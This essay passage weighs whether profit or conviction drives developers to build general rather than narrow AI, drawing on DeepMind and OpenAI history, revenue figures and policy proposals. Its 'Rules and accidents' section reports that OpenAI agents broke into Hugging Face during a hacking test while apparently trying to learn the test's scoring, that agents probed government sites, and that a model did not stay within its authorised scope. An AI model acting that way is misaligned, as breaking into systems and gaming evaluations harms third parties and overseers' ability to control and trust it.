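Narrow systems lead in every field where inputs are unlike text. We would expect this if skills carry over best between similar tasks, since reading about the weather teaches a model little about how air pressure over the Atlantic will change. For images, the advantage may be temporary. Florea and colleagues found that GPT-5 beat its predecessor GPT-4o by 10 to 40 percentage points on mammograms, so a gap of about 20 points between GPT-5 and specialised systems could close within a generation or two, unless the specialised systems also improve.

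Limits on speed and cost probably last longer. A car has to start braking within a fraction of a second, using a computer that fits inside it, and a larger model usually takes longer to respond. General models are getting cheaper, but the same advances can make specialised models cheaper too.

The table isn't conclusive, because it covers only nine fields and someone else might fill in some of the cells differently. It also leaves out computing power, which may matter more than anything it includes. GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT and o3 beat o1-ioi using far more computing power, whereas the medical models beat general models of the same size.

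### How much work is left for the argument

AlphaFold and Waymo had plenty of protein structures and miles of driving to learn from, so their success doesn't refute the argument for general systems. But it does reduce the amount of valuable work the argument applies to. A developer that wants to profit from drug discovery, freight or weather forecasting can do so with a narrow system and may have no reason to pay for anything broader.

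Narrow systems can also take over parts of a broad job. If one reads a hospital's scans, the doctors have more time for patients who have three illnesses or won't take their medicine. That remaining work is harder to learn from records, so the argument would apply more strongly, but to a smaller share of the doctor's job.

A shortage of data can't explain why general models do so well in translation, mathematics and programming, because data is abundant in all three fields. One likely reason is that a single improvement to a general model raises its performance in many fields at once, while the maker of each specialised model has to train it again to keep up. Harvey and Bloomberg both faced this problem. Another likely reason is that a developer might train a general model on mathematics and programming to improve its other abilities, and in doing so make it better at mathematics than any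 model built for that purpose.

These pressures would favour general systems even if every job had as much data as Go, so the spread of general models is only weak evidence that they are worth building because data is scarce.

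## Whether profit is what moves developers

A general system can be a good investment even if its developers built it for other reasons. The premise about returns is that they motivate whoever decides what to build, which fits the early history poorly. DeepMind and OpenAI both set out to build general intelligence years before it earned any money.

### Aims before income

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. McDowell (2026) reports a conversation at Stanford University in which Hassabis recalled telling venture capitalists that he planned to solve intelligence, by which he meant building AGI, and then use it to solve everything else. The plan confused the investors. Hassabis said that if the company had failed, he would have found a way to do the same work in a university or elsewhere.

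*DeepMind and Google*, by Hodson, gives some support to Hassabis's account of his motives, though people who succeed often remember their motives as pure. Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation to a conference in San Francisco, mainly to meet its funder, Peter Thiel, who believed in AGI even more fervently than he did. DeepMind raised £2 million, £1.4 million of it from Thiel, and Google bought the company in 2014 for $600 million. In 2017 DeepMind earned its income from narrow applications, charging other companies in Google's parent group £54 million for services such as cutting data centres' energy bills, but it still lost £282 million.

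OpenAI (2015) began as a non-profit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", with $1 billion committed by donors. Its founders described existing AI systems as impressive but narrow, and expected researchers to keep reducing those limits until machines matched people at virtually every intellectual task.

Many investors thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was a poor investment. Six of them discussed it at a conference in Prague in August 2018 (Futurism, *If We Ever Want Artificial General Intelligence, Governments Need To Invest In*; date: GoodAI, *HLAI Conference*). They said venture capitalists want their money back, with a profit, within five to ten years, and AGI was too far away for that. They preferred companies with a good business model or valuable data, which usually meant a narrow product. One panellist thought the wait would be too long even for Google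 and IBM. They concluded that governments should fund AGI, and some added that governments should let private managers like themselves invest the money.

Researchers at the conference were more optimistic than the investors. World Economic Forum (2018) reports a poll of attendees in which 37% expected human-level AI within ten years, which was the longest the investors would wait. So the two groups disagreed partly about timing rather than about whether AGI would be profitable.

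The panel turned out to be wrong about private money. Within a year, Microsoft said it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The panel had also overlooked DeepMind, whose early investors made a 5,000% return without waiting for AGI, because Google bought the laboratory little more than three years after it was founded.

By then OpenAI had changed its structure. OpenAI (2019) explained that the most impressive AI systems used the most computing power, so it would need to invest billions of dollars. It created a company that could pay its first investors up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. But OpenAI still planned to develop technology rather than products, and hoped to work out how to make a return only after it had created safe AGI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would probably need more capital than any non-profit had ever raised,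 according to Fortune's *OpenAI will need more capital than any non profit has ever raised* (2019).

OpenAI seems to have sought money to fund AGI, rather than pursuing AGI for profit. The distinction isn't clear-cut, though. A company can expect an enormous return even when it has no income, and OpenAI expected that success would create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe its investors and employees.

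The need for money then gave investors more influence. OpenAI explained in *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* that investors providing such large sums wanted conventional shares. Fortune (2024) noted that under the arrangement at the time, investors would have gained nothing from AGI itself. Those who had already invested on these terms were presumably counting on products released before AGI. OpenAI has since given its investors conventional shares, and its *Our structure* states that all stockholders now benefit proportionally from any rise in the company's value.

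The founders' beliefs also affected how they tried to build general systems. Ngo told the podcast Manifold that when he worked at DeepMind, its leaders believed intelligence required "grounded, embodied data", meaning experience of acting in an environment. They put agents in simulated worlds and did very little work on language. Ngo's 2020 example of an agent that learns to follow instructions in a simulated world resembles this research. He also said that many of his colleagues would otherwise have been professors. Language models turned out to be more profitable, but few people could have known that at the time, so DeepMind's choice is only weak evidence that its leaders didn't care about profit. It is good evidence that their theory of intelligence determined which research they funded.

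### Who gains from generality

Developers, their customers, investors and researchers all have different reasons to want general systems, and sometimes they have reasons to want narrow ones.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, points out in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that a company with a general system doesn't have to choose a sector, because it can try all of them at once. He thinks the larger incentive for developers is the chance to replace workers. Few people would pay thousands of dollars a year for a tool that makes them more productive, but an employer would pay that much to replace them. If half of the world's $100 trillion annual output goes to labour, AI developers who captured 1% of that half would take in $500 billion a year. Drexler saw little economic pressure to build general agents, but he was comparing them with a set of services that could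 together do the same work.

Customers only care about their own work. Suppose 2,000 hospitals would each pay $500,000 a year for a system that reads mammograms very well, and 200,000 organisations, including those hospitals, would each pay $50,000 a year for a general model that reads mammograms less well. The narrow system would bring in $1 billion a year and the general one $10 billion. If the two cost about the same to develop, a developer that could build only one would choose the general model, even though the hospitals would prefer the narrow system.

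Another company can still build the mammogram reader, and several have. The hospitals lose out only when too few of them want the same system. If just 20 needed one for a rare disease, it would bring in only $10 million a year, so they would probably have to make do with the general model.

Investors need a return by a certain date, but they can divide their money among several companies. A fund with shares in ten developers may do well if one succeeds, so it can accept risks that could ruin a single company. Investors also disagree, depending on what they own. Aguirre finds it baffling that venture capitalists would support a race to AGI, since he expects the winners to destroy the start-ups that venture capitalists fund.

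Researchers are often motivated by curiosity and prestige as well as pay. Aguirre thinks that curiosity largely drove the field until about 2020, but that researchers are "no longer in charge". This view may underestimate their bargaining power. Hodson found that many DeepMind employees felt closer to Hassabis and his mission than to their parent company, and Google would rather have them working on AGI than see them leave for Facebook or Apple. Even a company that cares only about profit may therefore have to pursue an ambitious goal to keep the researchers it needs.

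### What general and narrow systems earn

General models now bring in a lot of money. Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $65 billion at the end of July, according to a source cited by Reuters (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, August 2026). OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearly $70 billion, according to unnamed sources cited by Axios (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, September 2026). Neither figure is audited, and OpenAI's is especially uncertain because a report six weeks earlier gave just over $40 billion.

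Annualised revenue is also easy to misread, because it usually means the latest month's sales multiplied by 12. A company whose monthly sales rise steadily from $2 billion to $5 billion over a year ends the year with annualised revenue of $60 billion, but has taken in only about $42 billion. We can't tell from any of these figures whether the companies make a profit.

*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the companies' combined capital spending is up 77% on the year before. Some of this pays for ordinary cloud computing rather than general AI. Still, Thiel could fund DeepMind out of personal conviction, whereas shareholders who finance data centres on this scale will expect a return.

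Companies that sell specialised AI products earn much less than those that sell general ones. Harvey, the legal AI company, announced in August 2025 that its annual recurring revenue had passed $100 million. OpenAI's was over $20 billion by the end of that year, about 200 times as much (Sherwood News, 2026, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*). But Harvey's product runs on general models, so part of what law firms pay for it goes to the developers of those models.

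The largest income from narrow systems is probably in advertising. Meta reported about $161 billion in advertising revenue for 2024, and it uses specialised models to decide which advertisement each person sees. It would sell some advertising without them, so AI doesn't account for all of that revenue. Even so, narrow systems may have earned more than general ones for most of the time that companies have been investing in general AI. Meta and Google have used their advertising income to pay for much of that investment.

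Developers of general models also sell versions for particular markets. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex for programming, and in September Google released a cyber-security version of its Gemini 3.8 Flash model. Such products let a developer pursue the best-paying tasks without giving up general pretraining, as economies of scope would suggest. They are consistent with a desire for profit, but also with a plan to build AGI and fund the work through sales.

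### Critics of the goal

The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, argues that companies talk about AGI largely because it attracts investment and deflects scrutiny. If AGI is about to solve humanity's hardest problems, almost any present harm looks acceptable. The institute gives the example of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed concern about data centre emissions by arguing that people were not going to solve climate change by themselves. It also cites a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to define AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits.

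The institute compares this with the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the US government spent $1 billion. Officials hoped for general advances in AI and worried that Japan would make them first. The programme failed even by its own standards.

If the institute is right, a company can raise money by aiming for generality before it builds a general system, and even if it never does. The premise about returns concerns income from the system itself, so investment raised on the promise of generality would be a separate incentive. It might lead companies to build general models that customers would not have paid for.

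DeepMind's history is the best evidence against this. The goal of building AGI confused investors in 2010, and the 2018 panel in Prague wanted governments to fund it, so DeepMind's founders can't have chosen it because it was good for raising money. People who subscribe to ChatGPT or Claude are also paying for what these products can do now. But this doesn't address the point about scrutiny. Someone who sincerely believes that AGI will solve climate change may be just as quick to dismiss a data centre's emissions as someone who only claims to believe it.

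MIT economist Daron Acemoglu raises a different objection in *Distorted Innovation* (2023). He argues that markets can steer technology in the wrong direction when an invention's profit differs from its value to society, as when a profitable technology pollutes. He worries that AI companies put too much effort into replacing workers and too little into tools that make them more productive.

Taxes are one reason this could happen. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at 25.5% to 33.5%, but software and equipment at about 5% after the tax reforms of 2017. Suppose a company pays $100 for a piece of work, of which $25 is tax, and an AI system would do the same work for $90, of which $4 is tax. The company saves $10 by switching. But without the taxes, the person costs $75 and the system $86, so the switch wastes $11 of resources.

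Acemoglu assumes that profit steers developers and disputes whether the result is good for everyone else, so his objection doesn't count against the premise about returns. A defender of general systems could reply that the same model might replace a clerk in one company and help a doctor in another, so the harm depends on how customers use it. This reply is reasonable, but weaker if Aguirre is right that developers will earn most from replacing people. Governments can also choose the wrong direction, as the failure of the Strategic Computing Initiative suggests.

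### Rules and accidents

Making a model general brings some compliance costs. The European Union's AI Act sets rules for developers of models that display "significant generality" and can perform a wide range of tasks. They must document how they built the model, give information to companies that build products on it, adopt a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a general model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must also test for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

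A developer that breaks these rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. For a company with revenue of $70 billion, the maximum is $2.1 billion. Compliance probably costs much less, so the Act seems unlikely to make a large developer give up general models, though it could discourage a small one.

The Act also imposes heavy duties on narrow systems when they have high-risk uses such as hiring. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Until then, the law gives companies a slightly stronger reason to prefer narrow systems than lawmakers intended.

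Accidents have done more damage. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and that they seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Unlike a chess program, an agent that can write software, search for information and coordinate with others can use those skills in ways its developer never planned for.

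OpenAI interrupted some training in August. After further incidents in September, it paused most training of its most capable models, the Associated Press reports in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026). It also shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). These decisions presumably cost OpenAI revenue, but they don't reveal its motives, since a company that cared only about profit might also delay a product that could attack its customers. OpenAI also did not turn to narrow systems.

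### A proposal to favour narrower tools

Aguirre thinks governments should change developers' incentives. He wants to restrict systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, while leaving room for tools that lack at least one of the three. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, so it would stay under its existing rules. A capable general model that only answers questions would also face lighter rules.

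Aguirre's main tool is *strict liability*, under which a developer has to pay for harm even if nobody can prove the developer was careless. Developers could avoid strict liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow or passive, or that they can control it. Aguirre would also limit the computation behind any model's output to 10²⁷ operations at first, more than anyone had used when he wrote. Many narrow systems would be far below the limit. By his figures, AlphaFold used about 1/100,000 as much computation as GPT-4.

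Liability could change a developer's decision, but it has less effect when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a general autonomous system would earn $10 billion a year more than a set of narrower tools, but has a 2% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion a year, so a developer that had to pay for all of it would choose the tools. But a company with $200 billion in assets can pay at most $200 billion, so its expected liability is only $4 billion a year, and it would build the general system anyway. Aguirre wants executives to be personally liable in some cases, which would help, but he accepts that preventing large disasters ultimately requires regulation.

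One objection is that competition would defeat the plan. If one company or country restricts itself, its rivals can take its customers or gain a military advantage. Aguirre concedes that no party can easily stop alone, so he wants governments to restrain companies and make agreements with each other. He thinks governments could enforce these limits because so few firms make advanced chips and the machines that produce them.

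Recent events offer some evidence for both sides. OpenAI's pauses show that a leading developer can stop some work while its rivals continue, at least for a while. But Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to only the first by itself, as one would expect if competition limits what a company will do alone, because letting in evaluators harms a company much less than falling behind.

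The three properties are also technically hard to separate. Aguirre acknowledges that greatly increasing one tends to increase the others, and that a very capable general system may be easy to make autonomous. A customer could buy a passive model and write the software that lets it act. The rules would then also have to cover customers, who far outnumber chip-makers.

### Telling profit from conviction

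Developers who want profit and developers who want AGI will behave the same way as long as general models sell well, so observers can distinguish their motives only when the two aims conflict.

AlphaFold is one such case. Hassabis thinks its predicted protein structures would have been hugely valuable if DeepMind had kept them to itself, but DeepMind gave them away. He felt that DeepMind could pursue only a fraction of the possible uses and owed something to the scientists whose public data it had used. Google's executives agreed readily. This is evidence that profit didn't decide everything at DeepMind. But AlphaFold is a narrow system, and giving the structures away did not require DeepMind to choose between profit and generality.

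Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, faced that choice more directly. It stopped building its own large models in 2024, and its interim chief executive told the Financial Times that training them had become too expensive. It could use other companies' general models instead, so it didn't switch to narrow systems. So at least one developer stopped making general systems when the cost outweighed the return, but still found them useful enough to put in its product.

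Meta's behaviour is harder to interpret because it has extremely profitable narrow systems and still spends heavily on general ones. Its managers may expect the next billion dollars to earn more in general AI than in advertising, or they may fear that a rival's assistant will take Meta's users. Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of the votes at the company, may also just want to build general AI.

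A fall in the expected profit from general models would help show whether profit or conviction is the main motive for building them. Developers motivated mainly by profit should cut general pretraining and move their researchers and chips to whichever narrow products sell better. If conviction matters more, companies controlled by a founder committed to general AI should keep building general models longer than those that answer to ordinary shareholders. The comparison would have to account for each company's cash, since a rich company can afford to wait whatever its motives.

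Even a clear result about developers' motives would apply only to the developers that remain. Many people have wanted to build general intelligence, but investors gave large sums to only a few of them. Profit could therefore determine which laboratories grow, even if every founder was sincere.
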